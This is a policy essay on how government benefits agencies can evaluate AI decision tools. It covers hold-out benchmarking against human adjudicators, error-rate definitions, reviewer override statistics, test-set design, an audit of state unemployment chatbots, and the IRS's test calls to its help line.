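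Turning off the tool for a hold-out may not make officials work as they did before it existed. Judges who have spent a year responding to Insight's flags may learn to look for the kinds of error it flags and, even with it off, overlook the kinds it misses. Their decisions would then agree closely with the software's, and the agency could mistake that agreement for accuracy when both had missed the same errors.

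Engstrom and Ho raise this problem and suggest including people who had long experience before the tool arrived. That should work for some years, until those people retire and everyone left has trained with the software. Ho and colleagues advise agencies to measure how well staff perform before choosing a tool, which preserves at least one baseline that the tool could not have influenced. But a baseline from 2026 becomes less useful for estimating how people would decide in 2032, after the law and the mix of claims have changed.

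An independent panel also helps here, provided its members have not picked up the same habits. If they find errors that both the software and the unaided judges missed, the agency knows that agreement between the two is not good evidence that a decision is correct.

Officials may also lose the ability to decide cases unaided. This would matter even without benchmarking, because an agency needs people who can take over when the software fails or when a new law makes its training out of date. Engstrom and Ho argue that a hold-out protects against this loss, because it obliges the agency to keep enough people working on cases without the tool. Their prediction is plausible, but they do not estimate how much unaided practice an adjudicator needs to stay good at the job, and one claim a month may not be enough.

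Their two answers also call for different staffing. The agency would give the held-out claims to a few veterans to get a clean baseline, but would spread them across the whole staff, including people who have never worked without the software, to preserve skills. An agency could divide the claims at random between veterans and everyone else, and watch whether the gap in accuracy widens over the years. The initial gap would mean little, since the veterans may just be better adjudicators.

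### Claimants and reviewers with something to lose

If the tool is faster or more accurate than officials, people in the hold-out get worse service because of a random draw. The aide might wait weeks for a decision that other claimants receive in days. Engstrom and Ho reply that an agency adopting a tool does not yet know whether it works, so it cannot know which group will be worse off. In Michigan, claimants whose cases officials decided without the software would have been better off. Engstrom and Ho accept that the objection is stronger once a tool is strongly validated. An agency could shrink the hold-out as evidence accumulates, keeping just enough cases to notice if the tool's performance gets worse.

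The reply is weaker when switching off the tool makes the claimant do more work. Suppose a Medicaid agency uses software to match enrollees with payroll records that prove they meet the work requirement. Without the match, a held-out enrollee has to send in pay stubs, and some eligible people won't. Most of the people whose coverage Nebraska refused to continue had not sent in the information. The agency can avoid most of this harm by running the match without showing the official the result. It records the official's decision and, before a denial takes effect, checks whether the software found proof of eligibility. If it did, the enrollee keeps her insurance, and the agency can still use the official's original decision in the comparison.

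Reviewers may also have an interest in the result. Those who fear for their jobs might work unusually hard on held-out claims to make the software look bad. Reviewers who like the software might take less care, or decide as they expect it would. The agency can't hide which claims are in the test, because reviewers can see that the recommendation is missing.

Engstrom and Ho suggest that extra effort from reviewers may be welcome, since thorough reviewers will find unfamiliar patterns that developers can build into the tool. They also suggest having teams review held-out cases, which would make it harder for one person to slant the result and could set a "gold standard" for how to handle a case.

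Both suggestions would improve the decisions but undermine the baseline. If a team spends two hours on a claim that normally gets twenty minutes, its answer may be a good reference decision, but it no longer shows how well the agency performed before it had the tool. A tool could perform worse than that team and still be far better than an adjudicator with a full queue. The agency would do better to have ordinary adjudicators decide held-out claims under their usual workload, and have a separate team judge the results without knowing who or what made each decision.

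### What the proposal leaves open

Engstrom and Ho say that many details remain to be worked out, and they do not say how often an agency should repeat the exercise after it adopts a tool. Repeating it matters because a model can become less accurate as claimants, the economy or the law changes, and because people may learn how to evade it. In the trademark office, for example, an applicant could prevent the software from finding a similar logo by adding visual noise that no person would notice. A small, continuous hold-out would catch such a change sooner than a large one every three years, but the agency would have to keep running the old process indefinitely.

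They also leave open how many cases to hold out and who should decide them. The number depends on how rare the errors are and how small a difference the agency needs to detect. The choice between veteran staff and the whole workforce affects the result as well as the cost.

Perhaps the most important gap is who decides whether to revise a tool or shut it down. The team that bought the software is a poor choice. Ho and colleagues describe an older case in which another body had that power. In 1989 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) piloted an "expert system" that guided its telephone staff on what to ask taxpayers. Early results suggested a 21 percent improvement in accuracy. Congress's auditors then found that the IRS had not considered whether staff used the system properly, or used it at all. The White House budget office refused to give the IRS more money for the experiment until it did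 better testing.

The budget office could act because the IRS needed its money. An oversight board with authority to suspend a tool could play the same role, and it would have the benchmark data that Engstrom and Ho feared such a board would lack.

### Agencies that would rather not know

An agency that has spent millions on software has little reason to look for evidence that the spending was a mistake. Engstrom and Ho recall the city of Sunnyvale, California, which the Clinton administration held up in 1993 as a model of government by performance measurement. When the city's performance index fell, officials changed the weights, and when that didn't help, they dropped the overall measure.

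In a more recent example, Wisconsin's unemployment agency used a tool to remove about 169,000 holds on claims over roughly six months. Ho and colleagues report that the agency had compared the model's predictions with past manual decisions during design, but rejected a mandate to keep testing. It seems to have taken testing to mean retraining the model, which it thought necessary only after a significant change in law or policy.

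A vendor's contract can prohibit this kind of benchmarking. Ho and Martin describe a law school, with its own experts on AI governance, that was offered an AI platform on terms that barred it from any "test or review" of the system. A benefits agency that accepted such terms would be unable to use a hold-out. Ho and colleagues propose using contracts to support benchmarking instead. Agencies would first award several small trial contracts, require vendors to show that they improve on the human baseline, and negotiate refunds for tools that later fall well short.

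Engstrom and Ho do not expect many agencies to benchmark their tools voluntarily. They note that Congress could require benchmarking or tell courts to defer more to agencies that have done it, and that the president could order it. Courts could also rule that an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on a tool it has never benchmarked. Writing alone four years later, Engstrom thought legislators were unlikely to pass new rules for most government uses of AI, because for every scandal there is a success story. He expected the disputes to end up in court under existing law.

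### Does the Constitution require evaluation?

Ho and colleagues argue that existing law already points that way. The US Constitution forbids the government to take away a person's property without due process, and the Supreme Court treats public benefits as property for this purpose. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court set out what a judge must weigh when deciding how much procedure is due:

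- how much the person stands to lose;
- the risk that the current procedure will wrongly take it away, and how much additional safeguards would help;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

The argument depends on the risk of a wrong decision. An agency that has never tested its fraud software does not know how often the software leads it to accuse honest people. Claimants then bear a risk of unknown size, which nobody can weigh against the cost of reducing it. Ho and colleagues conclude that adopting such a tool without evaluation is likely to violate due process. They draw on the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argued in the 1970s that claimants get accurate decisions mainly when an agency manages quality across its whole caseload. Appeals correct the cases of people who appeal, but may leave the cause of the error in place.

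This is a good policy argument for evaluation, but as a reading of the law it has gaps, several of which the authors acknowledge. An unknown risk is not necessarily high, and an untested tool might be more accurate than the officials it replaced. A judge might also find that clear notices and a prompt appeal protect claimants well enough without any study of the software.

The litigation over Michigan's fraud system illustrates the difficulty. In the federal case, the court would not let the plaintiffs sue as a class because their circumstances differed, which left four plaintiffs. The appeals court then ruled that the agency's supervisors were immune because they had not violated clearly established law. It focused on the notices those four people had received, their opportunity for a hearing, and the months or years before they lost any money, and said little about how the agency had designed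 and supervised the software. Ho and colleagues report that, in a separate case, a Michigan court did find that the agency's use of untested automated decisions violated the state constitution.

Another objection is that agencies seldom evaluate their human procedures this rigorously, so a duty that applies only to AI would give them a reason to avoid using AI. Engstrom also worries that useful tools will sit unused because they attract scrutiny that the old process escapes. Yet the old process can violate due process too. Missouri's food assistance agency had so few staff that applicants could hardly schedule the required interview, and it then denied them for missing it. A federal judge ordered improvements. A hold-out answers part of the objection about unequal scrutiny, since it measures the officials along with the software.

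Even a court that accepted the whole argument might not order a hold-out. Ho and colleagues want the testing to match the stakes, with a basic accuracy check for software that digitizes documents and field experiments or randomized trials for software that decides claims by itself. They want human baselines "wherever possible," but concede that no existing law expressly requires an evaluation that includes one. The Missouri judge told the agency to report how long callers waited and what share of denials came from missed interviews, both of which an agency can calculate from its own records. The agency would have to do considerably more to run a random hold-out and have someone determine which decisions were right.

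## How to count errors and how many cases a test needs

An agency has to define a wrong decision before it can determine which decisions were right. Official error rates for benefit decisions are based on several definitions, and the most quoted rate is based on one of the broadest.

### How often officials get it wrong

Reviewers in SNAP, the main US food assistance program, check a sample of the cases in which a state denied, suspended or ended a household's benefits. In fiscal year 2023 they found errors in 44.5 percent of these cases, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. Reviewers record an error if the decision was wrong, but also if the notice was late or unclear, or if the state didn't follow the required procedure. Magesh and colleagues describe the 44.5 percent as incorrect denials, but the decision itself was wrong in 17 percent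 of cases. The definition has been this broad since fiscal year 2012, when a new rule added notices and timeliness to the review, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2024). Software that only wrote better notices could therefore lower the error rate by many points without changing who gets benefits.

Reviews of unemployment claims focus more on the decision. O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, reports that in 2023 states were wrong in 11.05 percent of denials that turned on how a job ended, as the aide's denial would. The share was 11.26 percent for denials over past earnings and 12.94 percent for denials over continuing requirements such as looking for work. A denial can also be the right result even though the state made an error in reaching it. In California, 97 percent of denials over earnings contained some error, but only 26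 percent were improper. In most of the others, the worker did not qualify, but the state had mishandled a required check of more recent earnings.

Other reviews measure errors in dollars instead of decisions. The U.S. Department of Labor estimated an improper payment rate of 14.41 percent in unemployment insurance for 2024, and USDA (2026) reported a payment error rate of 10.62 percent in SNAP for fiscal year 2025.

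| Cases reviewed | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| SNAP denials, suspensions and terminations, 2023 | Wrong decision, notice, timing or procedure | 44.5% |
| The same SNAP cases | Wrong decision | 17% |
| Unemployment denials over how a job ended, 2023 | Improper denial | 11.05% |
| Unemployment payments, 2024 | Money paid improperly | 14.41% |
| SNAP payments, 2025 | Money overpaid or underpaid | 10.62% |

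The definition of an error can also change. In 2022 SNAP began to count the entire benefit as an overpayment in cases with certain procedural errors, even if the household had received the correct amount, according to *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute. A state that adopted a decision tool that year and compared payment errors before and after might have blamed the software for an increase caused by the new counting rule.

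National averages make poor baselines for a particular agency. In fiscal year 2024, the broad SNAP error rate ranged from 7 percent in South Dakota to 82 percent in Georgia, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). In Massachusetts, 26 percent of unemployment denials based on how a job ended were wrong, more than twice the national share. These rates also measure the whole process rather than adjudicators' unaided judgment, since an employer may have reported the wrong wages or the state may already have been using software. An agency needs a hold-out to separate its officials' performance from the tool's.

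Adjudicators in the same office differ too, which Magesh and colleagues call "benefits roulette." An agency that assigns claims at random can calculate a minimum for their combined error rate. Suppose one adjudicator denies 30 percent of quit claims and a colleague denies 45 percent. Over many claims, random assignment gives both about the same share of people who deserve benefits. Whatever that share is, their error rates must add up to at least 15 percentage points. The agency can't tell from denial rates alone who is making the errors, and two adjudicators who both deny 30 percent may still be denying different people. To find out, the agency can give several adjudicators copies of the same closed files.

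### What makes a decision right

Because officials make so many mistakes, an evaluator cannot treat their decisions as the correct answers. Suppose officials are wrong on 10 percent of claims and a tool on 8 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 16.4 percent of claims, so an evaluator who counted every disagreement as the tool's error would report about twice its true error rate. The same method would give a perfect tool an error rate of 10 percent and a tool that repeated all the officials' mistakes, and made no others, an error rate of zero.

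A blind panel can supply a better reference decision. The agency removes the original decision and the tool's output from each file. Two experienced people then decide the claim separately, and a third settles any disagreement. The agency should record how often the first two disagreed. If they disagree on a fifth of quit claims, a two-percentage-point difference between the tool and the officials may reflect who was on the panel.

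Panels also make mistakes. If a panel is wrong on 3 percent of claims, and its mistakes are unrelated to anyone else's, a tool with a true error rate of 8 percent will appear to be wrong on 10.5 percent of claims, and officials with a true rate of 10 percent will appear to be wrong on 12.4 percent. The measured gap shrinks slightly, from 2 points to 1.9. Mistakes that the panel shares with the officials distort the comparison more. If both learned the same misreading of the law, the panel will approve the officials' errors and mark the tool wrong where it was right.

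A panel that reads only the file also can't account for facts missing from it. If nobody asked the aide what made her feel unsafe, the panel might correctly conclude that the file supports a denial, although she had good reason to quit. Reading the file is enough to compare how officials and a tool judge the same evidence. To find out whether claimants got what they were legally entitled to, someone has to investigate the facts beyond the file.

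Unemployment agencies already do this for a small random sample. Every week, states draw paid and denied claims, and investigators reconstruct each decision with newly verified information, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. A state normally reviews 360 to 480 payments a year, plus 150 denials in each of three categories: earnings, how a job ended, and continuing requirements. The investigators are independent of the original decision, but in the 2024 reviews, half of the cases about how a job ended included no claimant interview.

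The results suggest how much a panel would miss if it only read files. O'Rourke reports that the agency could not have detected the error by following its normal procedure in 21 percent of improper denials over how a job ended and 45 percent of those over earnings. But in half of the improper denials over how a job ended, the agency had noticed the problem and responded to it wrongly. A careful reader of the file would have a much better chance of catching those errors.

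SNAP has its own sample reviews, and an agency could add a benchmark to either program at modest cost. For each claim, it would record whether the tool was on, what the tool recommended and what the adjudicator did, then compare error rates when the regular reviews came back. Reviewers' files normally contain the original decision, so the agency would have to hide it until they had reached their own. It would also have to weight the results, because the program samples payments and each kind of denial separately, and pooling the reviewed claims would give the wrong overall error rate.

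### When review makes decisions better

With reference decisions, an agency can calculate whether its reviewers help. Suppose the tool gives a yes-or-no answer on each claim, and a reviewer either keeps it or reverses it. The result depends on:

- *e*, the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong;
- *d*, the detection rate, or the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct;
- *f*, the false override rate, or the share of right outputs that reviewers change to wrong ones.

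Some of the final errors are the tool's mistakes that reviewers missed, which make up *e*(1 − *d*) of all claims. Reviewers create the rest by reversing right outputs, which adds (1 − *e*)*f*. Therefore:

final error = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review, the error rate is *e*. Review lowers it only if *ed*, the share of all claims that reviewers correct, is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*, the share that they spoil. Dividing both by *ef* gives the condition:

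*d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

If a tool is wrong on 8 percent of claims, it gets 80 out of 1,000 wrong. Reviewers who catch 30 percent of its mistakes correct 24 of these and leave 56. If they also wrongly change 3 percent of the 920 right outputs, they add about 28 errors. The final error rate is 8.36 percent, so the agency would have made slightly fewer mistakes by accepting every output. But if its officials are wrong on 10 percent of claims when they work alone, using the tool with reviewers is still more accurate than the old process.

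These reviewers are ten times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. That isn't enough, because the tool produces 11.5 right outputs for every wrong one. The better the tool, the more selective its reviewers have to be:

| Tool's error rate | *d*/*f* must exceed | Final error if *d* = 30% and *f* = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 16.4% |
| 8% | 11.5 | 8.36% |
| 1% | 99 | 3.67% |

In the last row, the same reviewers more than triple the error rate of a very good tool. An agency that improves its software without rechecking its reviewers could have the same problem.

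Equivalently, more than half of the overrides must be right. Agencies can test this with little work by having a blind panel judge a random sample of the overrides and ignore the far larger number of outputs that reviewers left alone. In the worked example, reviewers override 5.2 percent of outputs, and 47 percent of those changes are right. The panel would find out whether review helps, but not the detection rate, because the mistakes that reviewers missed are among the outputs they left alone.

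For yes-or-no decisions with one right answer per claim, the formula is true by definition. People can still misuse it by assuming that *d* and *f* will stay the same when something else changes. If a tool's error rate falls from 8 percent to 1 percent, reviewers see far fewer mistakes and may stop looking for them, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Both would lower *d*, so the last row of the table may overstate how well reviewers perform. When a decision has more than two possible outcomes, such as a benefit amount, a reviewer can also replace one wrong answer with another, which the agency should not count as a detection because the claim is still wrong.

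The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose people review only the claims that the tool would deny, and the same rates apply. For every 1,000 denials, review reduces wrongful denials from 80 to 56 but adds about 28 wrongful payments. If an agency considers a wrongful denial five times as harmful as a wrongful payment, review reduces the harm from 400 units to about 308. By that measure review is worthwhile, even though the total number of errors rises from 80 to about 84. In general, the required ratio is (1 − *e*)/*e* multiplied by the harm of an error the reviewer adds and divided by the harm of an error the reviewer removes. Here it falls from 11.5 to 2.3. An agency that gave more weight to wrongful payments would need better reviewers.

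Agencies can also lower the required ratio by sending people only the uncertain cases. Suppose the tool marks 200 of 1,000 claims as uncertain, and 60 of its 80 errors are among them. The tool is wrong on 30 percent of these claims, so *d*/*f* only has to exceed 2.3. If *d* and *f* stay the same, reviewers correct 18 errors and add about 4, and the final error rate falls to 6.6 percent. But nobody reviews the claims with the other 20 errors, so this policy doesn't help the aide if her claim is one of them. Uncertain claims may also be harder for people, so the agency should measure *d* and *f* on those claims instead of using the values from the full caseload.

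### How many claims a test needs

Chance affects any comparison of error rates. If officials and a tool are equally accurate, one of them will still usually make more mistakes in a given sample. A common standard is to accept a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when none exists, and to require an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of a chosen size. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, the number of claims needed in each group is approximately:

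*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit and the 0.84 from the 80 percent requirement. The agency needs about 3,210 claims in each group to distinguish an error rate of 10 percent from one of 8 percent, and about 430 in each to distinguish 10 percent from 5 percent. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of claims needed.

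Every one of those claims needs a reference decision. For the larger test, two panelists who each spent half an hour per claim would together work more than 6,400 hours, or over three years of full-time work for one person. An agency that holds out one claim in twenty would also have to process about 64,000 claims to collect the 3,210 that officials decide alone. It could hold out fewer if it judged more of the claims decided with the tool, but even with an unlimited number of those, it would need nearly 1,800 held-out claims.

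Existing reviews cover far too few cases for this in any one state. At 150 a year, a state would need more than 21 years to collect 3,210 denials over how a job ended. In a specimen state report from the U.S. Department of Labor, 128 reviewed denials over earnings give an improper denial rate of 11.55 percent, with a margin of error of 5.95 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 6 percent to over 17 percent. Nationwide, states completed about 7,700 reviews of denials over how a job ended in the 2024 cycle, enough for a two-point comparison if half the claims had involved the same tool.

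Small agencies should therefore be cautious about reassuring results. Suppose an agency tests 150 claims in each group, and officials make 15 errors while the tool makes 20. The difference is not statistically significant, but the data are consistent with a tool that is anywhere from 4 percentage points better than the officials to 11 points worse. The test therefore doesn't show that the tool performs as well as people, though a vendor might report that it does. An agency should publish the range, and decide before the test how much worse a tool can be and still be acceptable.

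Subgroups have the same problem even in large agencies. If 5 percent of claimants need an interpreter, a test with 3,210 claims in each group will include about 160 of their claims per group. If officials are wrong on 10 percent of these claims, the error rate with the tool would have to reach about 21 percent before the test had an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. An agency that cares about these claimants has to hold out a larger share of their claims from the start and give those claims less weight in the overall average.

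A small agency can still learn more from its cases by combining its results with those of other states that use the same tool under similar rules. It can also run the tool on claims that officials decide without seeing its output, then compare the two answers to each claim. When both answers to a yes-or-no question agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the claim doesn't affect the difference between the two error rates. Suppose officials are wrong on 10 percent of claims, the tool is wrong on 8 percent, and they disagree on 12 percent. The agency would then need about 2,350 claims, and its panel would have to judge only the 280 or so in dispute. But the panel would never see the claims that both got wrong.

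Some differences are too small to be worth testing for. In the worked example, review raised the error rate from 8 to 8.36 percent. Confirming that with separate groups would take about 91,000 claims in each. Judging the overrides instead would take about 1,600 of them, drawn from some 31,000 reviewed claims. An agency that can't test that many may still be able to rule out a large benefit from review, which could be all it needs to know if review is expensive.

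The formula assumes that each claim is separate evidence. That assumption fails if the agency gives the tool to some adjudicators and not to others, because claims decided by the same person tend to go wrong in similar ways. With 50 claims per adjudicator and a correlation of only 0.02 between claims decided by the same person, the agency would need about twice as many claims as the formula gives. Switching the tool off at random for individual claims avoids most of this increase, because each adjudicator then works both with and without it.

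### Outcomes that nobody sees

A large sample doesn't help if the agency learns the right answer only for cases decided one way. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and bail is the standard example. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of them fail to return to court. A tool would have released 750, including 100 whom the judge detained, and nobody can observe whether those 100 would have returned.

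A judge may detain defendants because of something that isn't in the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If a vendor assumes that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar charges and records, the tool will look safer than it is. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, analysts can learn something from the defendants whom lenient judges release and strict judges would have detained, though they still learn nothing about defendants whom every judge detains.

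Fraud detection has a similar gap. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 of 100,000 claims, and investigators confirm fraud in 400. The agency knows that 40 percent of the flags were right, but not how much fraud the tool missed. If it then investigates a random 500 of the unflagged claims and finds 5 fraudulent ones, it can estimate that about 990 of the 99,000 unflagged claims are fraudulent, and that the tool caught fewer than a third of all cases. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five cases, but without the random sample the agency would have had none. It might also have retrained the tool on only the flagged claims, which would have reinforced its tendency to flag similar claims and miss other fraud.

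Benefit denials are easier to check than bail decisions. A detained defendant never gets the chance to miss court, but an investigator can still ask the aide why she quit, whether or not the state paid her. But someone has to review the denials. The federal review program has data on paid unemployment claims from 1988 but began reviewing denials only in August 2001. Until then, its regular samples could show that a state had paid ineligible people, but not that it had denied eligible ones. A benchmark needs reference decisions for both paid and denied claims, in the hold-out group and in the group decided with the tool.

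### Planting errors on purpose

An agency can also measure reviewers' detection rate by planting errors, as in the Dutch "mystery shopping" proposal and the airport X-ray tests. In a benefits agency, a panel would settle the right decision for a set of closed claims. Staff would then attach a wrong recommendation to some files and a right one to the others, and mix them into the reviewers' ordinary work. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, and *f* is the share of right ones they reverse. The test has to include enough right recommendations to measure *f*, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect detection rate.

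Planting errors takes much less work than waiting for real mistakes. To find 100 real errors, a panel would have to judge about 1,250 outputs if the tool is wrong on 8 percent of claims, and 10,000 if it is wrong on 1 percent. With 100 planted errors, an agency that measured a detection rate of 30 percent could place the true rate between about 21 and 39 percent. The test needs more correct recommendations than planted errors, because false overrides are rarer and small differences in their rate, *f*, matter more. With 1,000 correct recommendations, an agency that measured a false override rate of 3 percent could place the true rate between about 2 and 4 percent.

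The result holds only for the kinds of mistake the agency planted, so the best test errors are the tool's own past mistakes, as found by earlier panels, appeals or random reviews. Errors drawn only from appeals would be a skewed sample, because many claimants never appeal.

Planted errors should also be about as frequent as the tool's real ones, because reviewers who keep finding mistakes may become more alert than they are in normal work. A test with 100 wrong recommendations among 1,100 files has an error rate of 9 percent, which is realistic for the tool in the worked example but far too high for one that is wrong on 1 percent of claims. For the better tool, the agency would have to spread the planted errors over roughly 10,000 files, most of which could be ordinary live claims. It should also tell staff that tests take place but not when, and block any letter or payment that a test file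 would otherwise trigger.

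## Test sets and outside audits

An agency can also use closed claims to test a tool before buying it. Staff write a fixed list of questions and an answer key, run the questions through the tool, and calculate the share it gets right. AI researchers call this a benchmark and use it to compare models.

Florida requires a worker's total earnings over a 12-month "base period" to be at least 1.5 times her earnings in her best quarter. If a test question asks whether a worker who earned $7,000 in total and $3,000 in her best quarter meets this requirement, the correct answer is yes, because $7,000 is more than 1.5 times $3,000, which is $4,500. No formula can determine whether the care home aide had good reason to quit, so an agency that put her file in the test would need a panel to write the answer key. For a tool that drafts questions, the key might list the facts an adjudicator should ask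 about, including what made her feel unsafe.

An agency can reuse a test set at little expense. It can give every vendor the same questions, see which rules each product gets wrong, and repeat the test whenever a vendor changes its model. But the score is only an estimate. A tool that gets 180 of 200 questions right scores 90 percent, but its true rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 86 to 94 percent.

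*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) points out that a model may also have had the test questions in its training data, and can then score well but still do badly in real use. An agency can reduce this risk by writing secret questions from its own closed files. If the test runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor may be able to see the questions, so the agency should write some new ones for each round.

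### Four things to ask of a benchmark

An agency might prefer to rely on a published test because writing a good one takes work. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 1,300 papers on benchmarks for AI agents, meaning software built on language models that carries out several steps with little supervision. They drew four criteria from research on public administration and found no benchmark that met them all.

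They want a benchmark to follow a whole process, in which later tasks depend on earlier ones. For the aide's claim, the software might have to find where she and her employer disagree, draft questions, read the replies, apply the law and write a notice. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time and its mistakes are unrelated, it will complete only 77 percent of claims without a mistake. A test that supplied a correct file at the start of each step would not show this lower rate.

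Each task should also be realistic, and so should the mix of tasks. A realistic file might include a blurred pay stub and an employer's reply that doesn't answer the question. The mix matters because it affects the score. Suppose a tool is right on 98 percent of claims from people who were laid off and 80 percent of claims from people who quit. It will score about 96 percent on a test with nine layoffs for every quit, but only 89 percent in an office where half the claims are quits.

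The third criterion is that the work be specific to public agencies or subject to the same legal demands. In the aide's case, the software should have to apply her state's definition of a good reason to quit and write a notice that explains the grounds for a denial and how to appeal. Summarizing her complaint about staffing would not meet this criterion.

A benchmark should report cost and fairness as well as accuracy. A benefits agency would want to know the cost per claim, because running costs can vary by orders of magnitude between AI agents. It would also want separate error rates for groups such as claimants who write in Spanish.

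Rystrøm and colleagues found the papers by searching a preprint repository and the proceedings of major AI conferences for the terms "LLM," "benchmark" and "agent." They then used a language model to assess each paper against the criteria. To check and improve the model's instructions, the researchers labeled 54 papers themselves, with two people reading each one. Only 1.9 percent of the benchmarks reported fairness and 20.7 percent reported cost. Eight followed a process specific to the public sector, on subjects such as court administration, climate finance, logistics and security, but none of the eight covered benefits.

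The language model made mistakes in this screening, and it often disagreed with the researchers about whether a benchmark followed a process. They argue that this doesn't threaten their main finding, because the model was generally more lenient than they were. That is true for process and realism, but the model was stricter about relevance to the public sector. In the comparison sample, it counted 15 percent of papers as relevant and the researchers 24 percent, so it may have missed some suitable benchmarks in the full set. The finding is more secure than this suggests, because only one paper on any subject reported both cost and fairness.

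An incomplete benchmark can still be useful. For instance, an agency could use a general test to learn whether a model reliably fills in forms in the required format, then run its own tests on the legal questions. The search terms also favored agents over software that only answers questions. Emaan Hariri and Ho have built a benchmark on state unemployment laws, and Ho and colleagues drew on it when they tested the chatbots that states offer to claimants.

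### The audit of state chatbots

Ho and colleagues searched Google for chatbots on each state's main website and unemployment pages and found them in 25 states. They asked each chatbot how to file for unemployment insurance, which documents a claimant needs, and whether someone who quit for health reasons could qualify. They counted a response as "meaningfully helpful" if it addressed the question directly or linked to a page that did. For the question about quitting, they expected the chatbot to explain that eligibility depends on the case and to link to the rules.

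Fourteen of the 25 chatbots gave a helpful response about filing, eight about documents, and six about quitting. New York's chatbot, which had won an innovation award, failed all three questions. Georgia had claimed its chatbot identified requests correctly 99 percent of the time, but the chatbot could not answer the question about documents. New Jersey's chatbot responded to that question with a notice that pandemic benefits had ended, which could lead a claimant to think unemployment insurance was no longer available.

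Most of these chatbots matched what a user typed to a prepared answer. Five appeared to use generative AI, which composes a new answer each time, and these did much better. Ho and colleagues gave those five a harder test of 11 questions that covered personal scenarios and details of state policy.

| State | Correct | Wrong, contradictory or unverifiable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 10 | 1 | 0 |
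| Mississippi | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Florida | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Michigan | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| South Dakota | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The chatbots did worst on dates and arithmetic. Florida's chatbot stated the earnings rule correctly but then wrongly concluded that $7,000 was too little. South Dakota's gave a base period that ended months after the unemployment did, although a base period should come before the unemployment starts. The chatbots did better on a question from someone who had quit because of an unpleasant boss and was sure he still qualified. None agreed with him, and four pointed out that some reasons for leaving, such as unsafe conditions, can count as good cause.

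Together, the five chatbots answered 39 of 55 questions correctly, or 71 percent. Ho and colleagues deliberately included types of question that language models tend to get wrong, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often the chatbots give claimants correct information. A chatbot could pass the easier test by supplying a link, even if a claimant would then struggle to find the answer on the page.

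The audit also has no human baseline. Ho and colleagues found no public data on how accurately call center staff answer questions about unemployment insurance or food assistance. Unemployment agencies often give this work to their newest employees. In 2021, researchers who made 2,000 calls to government offices reached a person on fewer than 40 percent of their calls to unemployment agencies. Even if staff gave the right answer on 90 percent of the calls they took, fewer than 36 percent of all calls to the agencies would have produced one. A chatbot that makes some mistakes could help more people than that, though it could also mislead more people.

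Claimants usually bear the cost of bad advice from the government. The Supreme Court has held that someone who fails to apply for benefits because an official wrongly told her she was ineligible generally can't hold the government to the mistake. Ho and colleagues expect courts to treat a chatbot's mistakes the same way.

Audit results also go out of date, so an agency that wants to know how good its advice is has to keep checking. In an earlier version of the test, in August 2024, Indiana's chatbot gave the wrong rule for when a worker must have earned part of her wages. By July 2025, its only error was to give the weekly job-search requirement as three activities instead of two, and Nevada's chatbot had disappeared.

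### Decades of test calls to a tax help line

The IRS has done this for its telephone help line, which it opened in 1974. Four years later, a congressional committee asked Congress's auditors to find out how many calls were answered, how long callers waited and how often they got correct answers. In a small first sample, IRS staff answered 96 percent of calls, after about a minute on average, and 87 percent of their responses were correct. In 1987 the auditors reported wrong or incomplete answers 38 percent of the time. They had improved their questions and sampling by then, so the two results don't prove that the staff had got worse.

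The IRS accepted that the auditors' questions were reasonable but objected to the survey's design. In 1988 it started its own program of test calls, with questions meant to be closer to what taxpayers ask. The auditors checked the program and by 1989 considered it reliable. They admitted that nobody knew what a representative set of questions would look like. Any agency writing a test set will have the same problem.

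By 2008 the error rate had fallen to 9 percent, but callers were finding it harder to get help. The IRS was planning for nearly three in ten calls not to reach a member of staff, and for the rest to wait almost 12 minutes on average. If the IRS had measured only accuracy, the help line would have looked like a clear success.

The IRS now records calls and reviews a random sample. Reviewers check whether staff gave the right answer, followed procedure, behaved professionally and dealt with the call promptly. For 2023, Ho and colleagues report accuracy on tax law questions as 90.4 percent in one place and 91.4 percent in another.

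An evaluator who places test calls knows the right answer in advance and can ask the same question every year. Recorded calls show what the public actually asks, but reviewers must work out the right answer each time. An agency that uses both will have a human baseline ready when a vendor offers it a chatbot. The Department of Labor doesn't require states to evaluate their unemployment call centers regularly.

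### Buying the right to test

Contract terms that forbid testing may be negotiable. The law school that nearly accepted such terms got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. Ho, Martin and Tagal suggest that the clause may have been standard wording, and that the school may have had more bargaining power than it expected. A benefits agency about to become a vendor's first large public customer could also have more bargaining power than it expects.

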